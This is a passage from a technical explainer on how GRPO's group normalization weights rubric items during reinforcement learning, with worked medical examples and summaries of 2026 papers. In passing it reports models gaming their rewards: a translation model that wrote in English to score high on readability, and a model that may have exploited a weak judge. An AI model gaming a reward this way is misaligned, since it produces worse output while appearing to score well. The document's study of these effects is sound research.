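Another common method, RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out), subtracts the average reward of the other answers in the group from each answer's reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that RLOO's advantages equal Dr. GRPO's multiplied by $G/(G-1)$, so they also scale with the points at stake.

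Removing the divisor makes advantages smaller, which complicates comparisons between methods. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that advantages shrink by a factor of nearly three for a single success in a group of eight, and by about ten in groups of 64 to 128. In the cough syrup group, the factor is about four. A developer can offset a uniform reduction with a higher learning rate, and optimizers such as Adam, which rescale gradients by their recent size, offset much of it automatically. Neither removes the differences between prompts in the same batch.

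### A divisor for the whole batch, and the small constant

A developer can also keep the advantages at a convenient size by centring within each group and then dividing by one standard deviation for the whole batch. Take a batch of two prompts, each with a 25-point rubric. In one group the answers differ only on a 1-point item, in the other only on a 10-point item, and half of each group meets the item. The advantages are as follows:

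| Method | Group that differs on 1 point | Group that differs on 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Standardization within each group | ±1.00 | ±1.00 |
| Centring only | ±0.02 | ±0.20 |
| Centring, then one divisor for the batch | ±0.14 | ±1.41 |

The batch-wide divisor preserves the ten-to-one ratio, but it makes a group's advantages depend on the other prompts in the batch. The same four answers get smaller advantages when the other groups have large spreads.

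Adding a batch-wide divisor after standardizing each group is much less useful, because the weights have already cancelled. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) derives the effect for a single reward. If $M$ of the $B$ groups have any spread, the mean squared advantage over the batch is $M/B$, so the second division multiplies every advantage by $\sqrt{B/M}$. This doubles the advantages when only a quarter of the groups vary, but it still treats the 1-point group and the 10-point group equally.

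Training programs usually add a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, as in Hu and colleagues' formula, so scale invariance is only approximate. In a 300-point rubric, a 1-point item met by half the group produces a spread of about 0.0017 if nothing else varies. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the advantages shrink by 6%, which hardly matters. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, they shrink by 86%, and expressing the reward in points instead of as a fraction would reverse almost all of that loss. This can matter in practice because rubrics can be long. Yang and colleagues' medical training rubrics contain 8 to 67 items, about 30 on average.

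### Whether light items can outweigh heavy ones

The expression $w^2p(1-p)$ suggests that light items with mixed verdicts will often dominate heavy items with nearly uniform ones, since $p(1-p)$ approaches zero as the pass rate approaches 0 or 1. In a finite group, this is mostly wrong for yes/no items that vary. At least one answer has to differ from the rest, so the spread of the verdicts can't fall below $\sqrt{G-1}/G$, and it can't exceed 1/2. The largest possible ratio between the spreads of two varying items is therefore

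$$\frac{1/2}{\sqrt{G-1}/G}=\frac{G}{2\sqrt{G-1}} .$$

| Group size | Smallest spread of a varying item | Largest ratio of spreads | Lightest item that can match a varying 9-point item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.433 | 1.15 | 7.8 points |
| 8 | 0.331 | 1.51 | 6.0 points |
| 16 | 0.242 | 2.07 | 4.4 points |
| 64 | 0.124 | 4.03 | 2.2 points |

The last column assumes the most favourable case for the light item, in which half the group meets it and only one answer differs on the 9-point item. On Gunjal and colleagues' scale, an Important item (0.7) can narrowly outweigh an Essential one (1.0) in a group of eight, but an Optional item (0.3) needs a group of at least 44 to do so. These limits apply to two uncorrelated yes/no items that both vary, and a light item can still dominate in other circumstances.

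The simplest case is that the heavy item doesn't vary at all within a group. An item that one answer in a hundred meets has a long-run variance of about 0.01, compared with 0.25 for an item that half of them meet. In 92% of groups of eight, no answer meets the rarer item, so its share of the variance is zero. In nearly all the others, exactly one answer meets it, and its standard deviation is 0.33. If a 1-point item is the only one that varies in a group where no answer meets the heavy item, its share is 100%, and standardization gives it full-sized advantages.

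Several light items can also outweigh a heavy one if they vary together. Suppose a rubric has one 9-point item and four 3-point items, half the group meets each item, and all five are uncorrelated. The four light items then account for 31% of the variance. If the light items always get the same verdict as each other, they act as a single 12-point item and their share rises to 64%. Splitting one requirement into several similar items can thus raise its influence even if each has a low weight.

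Yang and colleagues give an example of overlapping items in a 16-item rubric for a question about the age at which children get nursemaid's elbow, a common dislocation. One item asks for a short explanation linking the risk to ligament laxity, and another requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity". A single sentence could satisfy both. To measure how much items overlap, they randomly removed half the items from the rubrics for eight scientific prompts and rescored 16 saved answers to each prompt. This reduced the reward's variance by only 20%, whereas it would have reduced it by about half if the items had been uncorrelated. The difference is large, though eight prompts are a small sample.

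Items can also be negatively correlated. The same rubric rewards giving the age range briefly and listing at least three anatomical factors. Suppose the list is worth 9 points and brevity 3, and that two of four answers provide only the list while the other two are only brief. The totals are 9, 9, 3 and 3. The list has a variance share of 150% and brevity has one of −50%, so training discourages brevity even though brevity earns points. The negative covariance also reduces the spread to 3 points, compared with 4.7 if the items were uncorrelated. Hu and colleagues note that a smaller divisor produces larger advantages for the same centred rewards.

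### Items scored on a scale

Graded scores remove the lower limit on spread, because answers can differ by very little. If a judge gives partial credit on a 9-point item, and half the answers get 0.7 of the points and half get 0.8, the item's weighted spread is 0.45 points. A 1-point yes/no item that half the answers meet has a spread of 0.50, so it outweighs the 9-point item. A graded item can also outweigh the others, as when a developer adds a raw rating from 1 to 10 to a list of 1-point items. Ratings split evenly between 4 and 8 have a spread of 2, four times the maximum for a 1-point yes/no item.

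Hu and colleagues give an example with three rewards for four answers. The first two are almost perfectly correlated, and the third has a much larger scale. The third reward's own variance is 14.17, about 91% of the total of 15.55. Its share is 93% when its covariances are included.

Ichihara and colleagues found a similar imbalance in translation from English to Japanese. Their reward was the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score, and readability had the larger spread throughout training runs with a model called Sarashina. GRPO raised the readability of another model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. In one case, the trained Llama model avoided difficult Japanese words by writing in English, and scored 0.99 for readability. A judge model preferred its translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time. The imbalance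 did less harm with Sarashina, where accuracy also fell but the judge preferred the trained model 66% of the time.

Dropping the divisor doesn't correct an imbalance within a group, because it leaves every variance share unchanged. With Llama, Dr. GRPO moved both scores in the same directions as GRPO did, but by less, to 0.77 for readability and 0.63 for accuracy. Smaller advantages may explain the smaller changes. The judge preferred Dr. GRPO's translations 42.6% of the time.

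In a simpler test, Ichihara and colleagues trained a small network to choose among 50 actions using the sum of three rewards with very different variances. GRPO and Dr. GRPO both learned the low-variance rewards slowly or not at all. Most of the variation in the largest reward was random noise, so its high share of the variance didn't make it a better guide to good actions. Rubrics call for the same caution because inconsistent verdicts from the judge also add variance.

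### The dispute over the divisor

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, argue that dividing by the spread sets a suitable step size for each question. Where the expected reward curves sharply, a long step can overshoot, so a standard rule makes the step inversely proportional to the curvature. In their simplified model, which has right-or-wrong rewards and one correct answer per question, the curvature of a question's expected reward near the current parameters is at most a constant times the spread of its rewards. Dividing by the spread therefore gives longer steps where the bound on curvature is low and shorter steps where it is high. If the average spread stays below 0.4, they can guarantee faster convergence than without the division. The proof assumes that learning one question doesn't interfere with learning another.

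They tested the idea on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a separate divisor for each question worked better than no divisor or a shared one. The benefit appeared in the middle of training, when the spreads differed more between questions. With seven billion parameters, the differences were no longer statistically significant. Bay and Yearick found some further support in a simulation of 6,000 prompts, where GRPO improved on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled. However, according to *Reinforcement Learning*, dividing by a very small spread can make gradients unstable.

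These results are hard to apply to rubrics. A right-or-wrong reward is always worth one point, so its spread depends only on how often the model succeeds. The spread of rubric scores also depends on how many points separate the answers, so adapting the step size to the spread removes the rubric author's judgement of how much the difference between those answers matters.

Tang, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Plan-R1*, observed this in a route planner for self-driving cars. Their reward multiplies safety checks, such as avoiding collisions, by a weighted sum of scores for comfort, speed and progress. After the planner's initial training on human driving, nearly 80% of groups contained no safety violations, and their routes differed mainly in minor ways such as comfort. Standardization made those differences count about as much as the difference between a safe route and a collision. Training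 with GRPO improved the planner's overall score but lowered its collision-avoidance score from 94.83 to 93.87 out of 100.

When Tang and colleagues divided by a fixed constant instead of the group's spread, the collision-avoidance score rose to 97.32. A fixed constant keeps the same proportions between groups as Dr. GRPO. The progress score was lower than under GRPO (91.94 compared with 94.11), but the overall score was higher. A driving planner differs a lot from a language model, and multiplying by a safety check creates larger gaps than adding weighted items. But the same problem could arise with any reward if groups with small reward differences greatly outnumber groups with large ones.

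Much of the disagreement depends on whether learning from one prompt interferes with learning from another. If it doesn't, as Ge and colleagues assume in their proof, the model can eventually learn from all of them, and the divisor mainly affects how quickly it does so. If a group that differs on tone and a group that differs on emergency care push the same parameters in opposite directions, the relative size of their advantages helps determine which way the parameters move. The relative size also matters if training stops before the model has learned from both groups. Developers who want 10 points to count for more than 1 in these cases have a good reason to drop the group's divisor or to use a single divisor for the whole batch.

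## One rubric calculated at three points in training

A single rubric shows how centring and the divisor act together as items stop varying and start again. Suppose a user who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, has been taking ibuprofen for back pain and now has black stools and feels faint. Ibuprofen makes bleeding more likely in people on warfarin, and black stools can be a sign of it. An invented rubric for this prompt has four items:

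| Item | Requirement | Weight | Share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Urges emergency care | 10 | 48% |
| B | Names the drug interaction | 7 | 33% |
| C | Asks about other medicines | 3 | 14% |
| D | Uses short headed paragraphs | 1 | 5% |

The model writes eight answers each time, and the spread is the population standard deviation, as in GRPO's advantage formula. Some training code uses the sample standard deviation, which divides the squared deviations by seven instead of eight. Yamani uses the sample version in *Advanced Understanding of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in DeepSeekMath* for a group of four right and four wrong answers and gets advantages of ±0.94, where the population formula gives ±1. In a group of eight, the sample version multiplies every advantage by about 0.935, so the ratios between advantages stay the same.

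### Stage one: two light items vary

Early in training, all eight answers urge emergency care and none names the interaction. Answers 1 and 2 ask about other medicines. Answers 1, 3, 4 and 5 use short headed paragraphs.

| Answer | A | B | C | D | Total | Total minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 14 | +2.75 | +1.98 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 13 | +1.75 | +1.26 |
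| 3, 4, 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 11 | −0.25 | −0.18 |
| 6, 7, 8 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | −1.25 | −0.90 |

The mean is 11.25 points and the standard deviation is 1.39. C and D are uncorrelated, so the variance of 1.94 squared points is the sum of 1.69 from C and 0.25 from D. C contributes 87% of the variance with 14% of the rubric's points, and D contributes 13% of the variance with 5% of the points. A and B account for the other 81% of the points but contribute no variance.

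Training on this group mainly reinforces asking about other medicines. Asking raises an answer's advantage by 3/1.39, or 2.16, and using headings raises it by 0.72. This three-to-one ratio matches the ratio of the weights, so normalization preserves the rubric author's priorities between the two items that vary. Answers 3, 4 and 5 have headings, but their advantages are slightly negative because they don't ask about other medicines.

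The model learns nothing here about naming the interaction, the second most valuable item in the rubric, though it may well be able to do it. *RuACT* (2026) tested this with Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on medical items that all eight of its answers had failed. In fresh answers to the same prompts, the model met those items 1.13% of the time, compared with 91.25% when the prompt stated the item. At a pass rate as low as 1.13%, most groups of eight contain no passing answer to learn from.

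Answers can still start to differ on an item like B, because training on other prompts also changes the model. *RuACT* includes a case about a man with very high blood ammonia, graded on a ten-item rubric. Before training, all eight answers failed five of the items. After 200 steps of ordinary GRPO, four to six of eight new answers met each of those five. This is one selected case, and GRPO had trained the model on thousands of medical prompts by then, but it shows that the model can later meet an item that every answer in a group once failed.

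### Stage two: only the headings vary

Suppose the model has learned to ask about other medicines. Item C is now saturated, like item A, and every answer still fails item B. Half the answers use headings.

| Answers | A | B | C | D | Total | Total minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four with headings | 10 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 14 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Four without | 10 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 13 | −0.5 | −1 |

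Item D, which has 5% of the points, now determines the whole update. As in stage one, it is worth one point and four of the eight answers meet it, but the gap in advantage between answers with and without headings has grown from 0.72 to 2.00. Learning C removed C's variation from the spread, which fell from 1.39 to 0.50, and dividing by this smaller number made the same one-point difference count for almost three times as much.

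Without the divisor, and with rewards scaled from 0 to 1, the advantages would be ±0.5/21, or about ±0.024. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a widely used training library, describes a setting that turns off the division.

The model learns to format its answers. That may be harmless, but GRPO applies the same advantage to every token of an answer, so training also reinforces whatever else the four answers with headings have in common. If short paragraphs leave less room for explaining why the bleeding is urgent, training on this group favors shorter explanations. The ten points for urging emergency care don't counteract this as long as the judge marks item A as met.

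Items keep moving from varying to saturated. *RARE* (2026) recorded when each of its original rubric items first gave full credit to all eight answers. The cumulative share of items that had done so rose throughout training, and faster later on. The curves count only the first time, so they don't show how many of those items varied again.

A style item might not be the last to vary. In Tyagi and colleagues' image-and-text dataset, items about writing style had the lowest average variance of the six categories during training, at 0.080, because the untrained model already met most of them. The other categories ranged from 0.090 to 0.097. The arithmetic of stage two applies to any item with a low weight, including one about a minor fact.

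Suppose one of the four answers without headings named the interaction and earned B's 7 points. Its total would be 20, the spread would rise to 2.18, and its advantage would be +2.59. The advantage of the four answers with headings would drop from +1 to −0.17, and the other three answers would get −0.63. This single success would be enough to make training mainly reinforce meeting B. However, *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) warns that a rare correct answer gets this large advantage even if the model reached it by luck instead of sound reasoning. Here, an answer that guessed at an interaction would get the same +2.59 as one that worked it out.

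### Stage three: one answer omits the emergency advice

Now suppose the group is the same as in stage two, except that answer 1, which has headings, no longer urges emergency care.

| Answers | A | B | C | D | Total | Total minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | −8.25 | −2.62 |
| Three others with headings | 10 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 14 | +1.75 | +0.56 |
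| Four without | 10 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 13 | +0.75 | +0.24 |

The mean falls to 12.25 and the spread rises to 3.15. All seven answers that urge emergency care now have positive advantages, and the one that doesn't has an advantage of −2.62 despite its headings. The gap due to headings shrinks from 2.00 to 0.32. Item A's share of the variance rises from zero to 104%, and D's is −4%, because the answer that failed A met D, and the point for its headings offset one of the ten points it lost on A. If an answer without headings had failed A instead, its advantage would also be −2.62, and the gap due to headings would be 0.28.

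A's weight matters in this group in a way it didn't in the previous two. If A were worth one point, answer 1 would tie with the four answers that lack only headings, and all five would get −0.77. Those four get a positive advantage only if A is worth more than 4 points. Above 4 points, extra weight changes the penalty for failing A very little. Raising A from 10 points to 100 changes answer 1's advantage from −2.62 to −2.65, which is the limit for one failure in a group of eight.

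Without the divisor, the advantages on the 0–1 scale would be −0.393 for answer 1, +0.083 for the other answers with headings and +0.036 for those without. The lapse would get an advantage 16.5 times as large in magnitude as those in stage two, compared with 2.6 times under standardization. The gap due to headings would be 0.048 in both groups. The lapse shrinks that gap only under standardization, because it increases the standard deviation by which the advantages are divided.

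### How often a lapse shows up

Stage three partly answers an obvious worry about saturated safety items. An item such as A gets no reinforcement while every answer meets it, so training on headings could in principle erode it unopposed. But once the erosion produces a failure in a group, A re-enters the comparison at full weight and dominates it. If each answer lapses independently, the chance of seeing at least one lapse in a group is one minus the chance that every answer meets the item:

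| Lapse rate | Groups of 8 with a lapse | Groups of 16 with a lapse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% |
| 5% | 33.7% | 56.0% |
| 20% | 83.2% | 97.2% |

The correction becomes more frequent as lapses become more common. If training on headings raised the lapse rate from 1% to 5%, the share of groups of eight that penalize a lapse would rise from one in thirteen to one in three. A model therefore seems unlikely to drift far from urging emergency care on its training prompts without triggering this correction.

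Lapse rates around 1% are realistic for items that look saturated. When *RuACT* sampled new answers for items that all eight earlier answers had met, 98.25% met them again. If the lapse rate were 1.75% for every item, 13.2% of groups of eight would contain a lapse. The true share is probably lower, because answers probably lapse often on some items and almost never on others. Some of the apparent lapses may also be judge errors.

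A batch contains many groups, so even a rare lapse is likely to appear in some of them. *RuACT* trained on 64 prompts per step with eight answers each. If all 64 had a safety item with a 1% lapse rate, about five groups per step would contain a lapse. But the 200 steps covered 12,800 groups, fewer than the 17,926 prompts in the training set, so the run could finish without repeating a prompt. The warfarin prompt might come up only once, with a 92% chance that none of its eight answers contains a lapse. Protection against that lapse would then depend on lapses in other prompts, and on whether a correction for, say, chest pain carries over to bleeding.

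### Why the protection is only partial

Small groups often miss rare failures, and the usual group sizes are close to the worst. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) studied a related problem in mathematics, where a group can produce an update without sampling a rare kind of correct solution. It found that this is most likely at intermediate group sizes, because very small groups often produce no update and very large ones usually include the rare solution. The same pattern holds for lapses. If half of all answers use headings and 1% omit the emergency advice, independently of each other, the chance that headings vary and no lapse appears is 49% in groups of two, 92% in groups of eight and 53% in groups of 64.

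Plyusov and colleagues' remedy would make matters worse for item A because it shrinks the advantages in groups where most answers succeed. This stops training from concentrating on the most common correct solutions. With groups of eight, it raised the share of mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-7B could solve at least once in 256 attempts from 64.1% to 70.3%. But penalizing rare bad answers can require the opposite adjustment from preserving rare good ones. The method multiplies every advantage by the group's failure rate raised to an adjustable power. If a safety item were the whole reward and one answer in eight failed it, a power of 1 would reduce that answer's penalty from −2.65 to −0.33.

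A small group also limits the penalty for a lapse that is sampled. In a very large group with a 1% lapse rate and no other variation, each lapse would have an advantage of about −10. In a group of eight, a single lapse gets −2.65. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) tested for this effect on mathematics problems where exactly one of eight answers was wrong, by sampling 128 answers to each. Wrong answers were rarer than one in eight for 12 of 50 problems from one dataset and 21 of 50 from another, so the penalty in a group of eight had been too small for those problems. For the rest, the rate of wrong answers was about one in eight or higher.

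Bay and Yearick combine the missed groups and the smaller penalties in one measure, the average update as a fraction of what a very large group would give. For an outcome that occurs 5% of the time, a group of eight answers gives 54% of that update, and reaching 95% takes 69 answers. For a lapse that occurs 1% of the time, their formula gives 26% with eight answers and 37% with sixteen. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) describes the same situation in training, in which the remaining errors get increasingly large penalties as accuracy rises but appear so rarely that the corrections are sparse and potentially unstable.

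The update also pushes towards headings much more steadily than it corrects A. Bay and Yearick's formula for the update can be split into one term per item. Each term is the difference between the average gradients of answers that meet the item and answers that fail it, multiplied by a coefficient. That coefficient is the item's weight times the variance of its verdicts, divided by the group's spread. Headings have a coefficient of 0.50 in stage two and 0.08 in stage three, while emergency care has 0 and 0.35. A 1% lapse rate produces roughly 92 groups like stage two for every 8 like stage three. Over those 100 groups, the coefficients add up to 46.6 for headings and 2.8 for emergency care, a ratio of about 17 to 1. Without dividing by the group's spread, the ratio is about 3 to 1.

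The divisor therefore shrinks the effect of headings within the stage-three group but favours headings over the whole run, because it enlarges the advantages in the many groups where only headings vary. The ratio hardly matters if headings and emergency advice don't conflict, since nothing then counteracts even infrequent corrections. If they do conflict, the lapse rate has to rise before the corrections can balance the push towards headings, and it has to rise further with the divisor than without it.

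All of this depends on the judge marking the lapse as unmet. Item A requires only that the answer urge emergency care, so an answer that mentions it in the ninth paragraph can pass. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* evaluates medical models with separate physician-written criteria, including whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in the text. A model's referrals could go from clear to buried while all its answers still met A. In *RuACT*, a separate judge model scored the answers on a finer scale and found differences in quality on 71% of the items that all eight answers had met, which suggests there is often room for such a decline.

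## Measurements of how much rubric weight falls on items that do not vary

In the invented warfarin rubric, constant items accounted for 81% of the points at stage one and 95% at stage two. Real rubrics are less extreme, but researchers who count constant items find many.

### About half of all items before training

Tyagi and colleagues sampled groups of answers from two models as released, Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct and Gemma 3 12B-IT, using 1,300 prompts from their image-and-text dataset and the English part of HealthBench. GPT-5.4-mini judged every answer on every item. Depending on the model and dataset, 17–26% of items were saturated and 20–33% were uniformly failed, so only about half could affect the advantages.

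If rubric authors gave their highest weights to things a model does only some of the time, heavy items would vary more often than light ones. They don't:

| Item weight | Image-and-text items that varied | HealthBench items that varied |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 51% | 59% |
| 4 | 52% | 55% |
| 5 or more | 50% | 55% |

Tyagi and colleagues found almost no correlation between an item's weight and the variance of its verdicts. The top HealthBench row combines 5-point items with 10-point ones, so it can't show whether the heaviest items behave differently.

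### What "training pressure" measures

Tyagi and colleagues also report how much weight the constant items carry, using training pressure, which they define as an item's weight divided by the total weight of its category in that rubric. In the cough syrup rubric, the label item belongs to the category Context Awareness, and the caffeine and medical evaluation items belong to Completeness. With only these three items, the label item has 100% of the pressure in its category and the other two have 50% each in theirs. All four answers recommended checking the label, so all of the pressure in Context Awareness falls on a constant item, and none in Completeness does.

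Over the whole diagnostic, 45–51% of the rubric weight fell on constant items. This is close to the share of items that were constant, as expected if an item's weight is unrelated to whether it varies, so the weighted figure adds little to the plain count.

Constant items only shrink the centred rewards, and standardization undoes this, so they do not waste half the training effort. The cough syrup answers get the same advantages when scored on the Completeness items alone as with the full rubric, although the label item holds 28% of that rubric's weight.

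Weight on constant items weakens the training signal if the training method only centres the rewards, because centring doesn't undo the shrinkage. It can also reduce the influence of other items when the reward gives every category an equal share, as in one of the rewards Tyagi and colleagues use for comparison. Suppose the cough syrup rubric had another 7-point item in Context Awareness, and the answers differed on it. With the label item in the same category, the new item would control half of the category and a quarter of the reward, the same as the caffeine item. Without the label item, it would control half of the reward. The constant label item therefore halves the new item's influence relative to the caffeine item, and standardization can't restore it because it rescales both items equally. In a plain weighted sum, the ratio of the new item's influence to the caffeine item's would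 be 7 to 9 with or without the label item. Training pressure is therefore a reasonable measure of lost influence for a category-balanced reward, but not for the plain sum that most developers use.

The same caution applies to a replay in which Tyagi and colleagues rescored the saved answers with weight shifted towards varying items. The share of weight on constant items fell by 8 percentage points on the image-and-text prompts and 12 on HealthBench, and the average spread of the rewards grew by 25–37%. Part of that growth has no effect on training. If constant items hold 48% of the weight and 12 points of it move to the varying items in proportion to their existing weights, the varying items' share rises from 52% to 64%. Every gap between the answers' rewards then grows by 23%, and standardization divides that increase out. The rest of the growth presumably comes from changing the balance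 among the varying items, which alters the advantages.

### Item counts during training

The diagnostic used models that had not yet trained on these rubrics, whereas *RuACT* counted constant items throughout a 200-step run of ordinary GRPO with Qwen3-4B on medical prompts. Of 122,768 items in 12,800 groups, 35.7% were saturated (every response in the group passed) and 25.2% were failed by every response, so 60.9% were constant. The average rubric had 9.6 items, of which 3.8 varied. About 99% of groups contained at least one constant item, and 75% contained at least one of each kind.

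The constant share stayed between 59% and 61% at the training checkpoints shown, and the proportion of groups with at least one saturated item rose only from 88.8% to 91.5%. These results are compatible with the rising curve in *RARE* because that curve is cumulative, whereas *RuACT* measured each group as it came up, mostly on prompts the model had not yet trained on. The constant share can stay flat if varying items become saturated about as fast as uniformly failed items start to vary.

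The saturated share is well above the 17–26% that Tyagi and colleagues found. Training may have raised it, but *RuACT* also used a different judge and rubrics written by a language model instead of by people.

Rubric items selected in advance for separating attempts can still rarely vary within a group. *DRACO* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks, starts from eight attempts by an untrained model at each of 90 tasks. GPT-5.4 proposed items, and the researchers removed those that rarely applied or rarely separated the attempts, leaving 21. Failure rates on these items ranged from 81.8% for protecting secret values to 2.8% for using only allowed tools. The 2.8% rate is about 20 failures in 720 attempts, so at least 70 of the 90 groups had no failure on the tools item.

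Even when an item varies, training may not favour the answers that meet it. *CriPO* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of four answers that score 6, 4, 4 and 3 points. Only the two answers that score 4 meet one 1-point item, and training makes both less likely because they fall just below the mean of 4.25. The paper calls an item suppressed if the advantages of the answers that meet it add up to less than zero, or to exactly zero when no more than half the group meets it. A negative sum is equivalent to a negative variance share, and the item in the example has a share of −11%. Throughout the paper's training of Qwen3-4B on medical prompts, more than a quarter of the groups contained a suppressed item. Counting varying items therefore overstates how many requirements the update reinforces.

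### Groups in which every answer gets the same reward

When answers are scored only as right or wrong, every answer in a group often gets the same reward. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports that in a GRPO run on the MATH dataset with eight answers per group, 58.8% of training steps produced groups with no spread in reward. This share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late in training.

Ties should be much rarer when a judge marks a rubric's items separately. The average *RuACT* rubric has 9.6 items. If each item independently had a 61% chance of being constant, all of them would be constant in fewer than 1% of groups. The real figure is probably higher, because every response to an easy prompt can satisfy several items at once.

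Chen and colleagues measured ties in a system where the rubrics change too. A single Qwen3-8B model alternated between 50 steps of training on answers and 50 steps of training to write rubrics. At five points, they tested it on the same 100 prompts and counted the groups in which all the rewards were identical:

| Training step | Groups with identical rewards | Rubrics in a valid format |
|---|---|---|
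| 200 | 32% | 70% |
| 400 | 27% | 87% |
| 600 | 27% | 99% |
| 800 | 29% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 44% | 82% |

With only 100 prompts, each tie rate has a margin of error of nine or ten percentage points. There is no clear trend up to step 800, and the increase after that is based on a single checkpoint. Badly formatted rubrics probably don't explain the increase, because they were more common at step 200, when there were fewer ties.

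These counts of groups can't be converted into counts of items, because the judge, Qwen3-1.7B, gives only an overall score, so two answers could meet different items and still get the same score.

A tie could mean that all the answers are good or that all of them are bad. Chen and colleagues checked this in 32,653 groups from a run of their method, which switches to rubric training when too many groups have high, nearly equal rewards. In that run, 24.5% of groups were tied. Every answer scored at least 0.8 in 95.5% of the tied groups, and every answer scored 0.2 or less in only 2.2%.

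However, high scores were common overall, with every answer reaching 0.8 in 75.4% of all groups. Combining these figures gives a tie rate of about 31% among the high-scoring groups and 4% among the rest. High scores and ties clearly go together, but the link is weaker than it appears from the 95.5% figure alone. Chen and colleagues conclude that the tied answers meet every rubric item. This is plausible, but a lenient judge could also give 0.8 to an answer that misses something. Chen and colleagues also did not do this breakdown for the fixed-alternation run, so the cause of its rise to 44% is inferred from a different run.

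### Why the combined score varies less than its parts

Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, compared the variance of the total reward with the variance within classes of items. They sampled 16 answers from an untrained Qwen3-4B for each of HealthBench's 5,000 prompts, had Qwen3-32B judge them, and averaged the within-group variances:

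| Score | Average variance within a group |
|---|---|
| All items combined | 0.10 |
| Communication quality | 0.16 |
| Accuracy | 0.17 |
| Completeness | 0.18 |
| Instruction following | 0.20 |
| Context awareness | 0.20 |

A difference in scale can't explain the gap. Each class score is the points earned divided by the points available in that class, so every row uses the same range from 0 to 1. The combined score is a weighted average of the class scores, and averages vary less than their parts unless the parts move together. If all the classes have variance $\sigma^2$, each pair has correlation $\rho$, and class $m$ has a share $\beta_m$ of the weight, then

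$$\operatorname{Var}(R) = \sigma^2\Bigl[\rho + (1-\rho)\sum_m \beta_m^2\Bigr].$$

HealthBench rubrics contain 3.4 of the five classes on average. With equal weights, a variance of 0.18 and a correlation of about 0.36, the formula gives 0.10. Averaging over moderately correlated classes is therefore enough to explain the measured difference.

The variances are surprisingly high. In a group of 16, the variance of a score between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.267, so an average of 0.20 means answers differed sharply on most prompts. This is hard to reconcile with Tyagi and colleagues' finding that 41–45% of HealthBench items were constant, although they tested other models. The differences between the rows are probably more reliable than the variances themselves.

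Lan and colleagues argue that the lower variance of the combined score weakens the learning signal, and that this helps explain why training on one class at a time worked better in their experiments. But their advantage formula divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes differences in scale. In the cough syrup group, the Completeness score has a variance of 0.125 and the combined score has a variance of 0.065, yet both produce the same advantages. Training on one class changes which items the model learns from, and that may better explain the result.

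The formula also assumes that every class varies equally. In the cough syrup group, the Context Awareness score doesn't vary, so the combined score has more variance than that class rather than less. A model trained only on Context Awareness would learn nothing from these four answers.

### Group size, judge and model

Any count of constant items includes some on which the answers agreed by chance. *RuACT* estimated how many by drawing new answers from the untrained model for items that all eight earlier answers had failed. At least one new answer met the item in 17% of cases with 32 draws and in 21% with 64. If every such item had the average pass rate of 1.13%, 64 draws would have produced at least one success about 52% of the time. Most of these items must therefore have pass rates well below the average, while a minority account for most of the successes. Larger groups would reduce the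 share of items that every answer fails, but apparently not by much.

Judge errors have the opposite effect, making constant items appear to vary. The judge in the diagnostic by Tyagi and colleagues agreed with a stronger reference model on about 94% of verdicts. If the other 6% were random errors, 63% of truly constant items would get at least one wrong verdict in a group of 16 responses. Errors probably cluster on ambiguous items, which would make the effect smaller, but some items may still appear to vary only because the judge is inconsistent.

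A lenient judge raises the saturated share instead. Lan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with another copy of Qwen3-4B as the judge. That judge scored the trained model at 0.85, while Qwen3-32B scored it at 0.63. Leniency might not explain the whole gap, because the model may have learned to exploit the weaker judge. In either case, more items would be saturated under the weaker judge than under the stronger one.

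The language models of known size in these item counts have 4 to 12 billion parameters. On the same rubrics, a much stronger model would presumably have more items that every response in a group passes and fewer that every response fails, so the split between the two kinds shouldn't be assumed to hold for the largest models.

These counts do not show that constant items make the trained model worse. In the fixed-alternation run by Chen and colleagues, the average score on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 to 61.0 between steps 500 and 1,000, and ties became more common near the end. The ties may have slowed learning, or the model may have been near its best under that judge, which would produce more ties and little improvement. Distinguishing these explanations requires changing the weights or the items and retraining the model.

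## Training experiments that change item weights during training

In 2026, four research groups published methods that change item weights during training. Each method keeps the rubric's wording and recalculates the weights from the judge's verdicts on the model's current answers. POW3R and DIVA give more weight to items on which the answers split evenly. Focal Reward gives more weight to items that even the best answers still fail. Rubric Response Theory replaces the rubric author's points with estimates of how hard an item is and how well it separates good answers from poor ones.

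### How POW3R adjusts a weight

Tyagi and colleagues designed POW3R (Policy-Aware Rubric Reward) after finding that about half of all items are constant before training. POW3R multiplies the weight of each item of each prompt by a factor $\alpha_j$. The factors start at 1, and POW3R updates them after each epoch (one pass through the training prompts) as follows.

1. It computes a smoothed spread for each item from the fraction of answers that met it, $g_j = \sqrt{\bar v_j(1-\bar v_j) + 0.0001}$.
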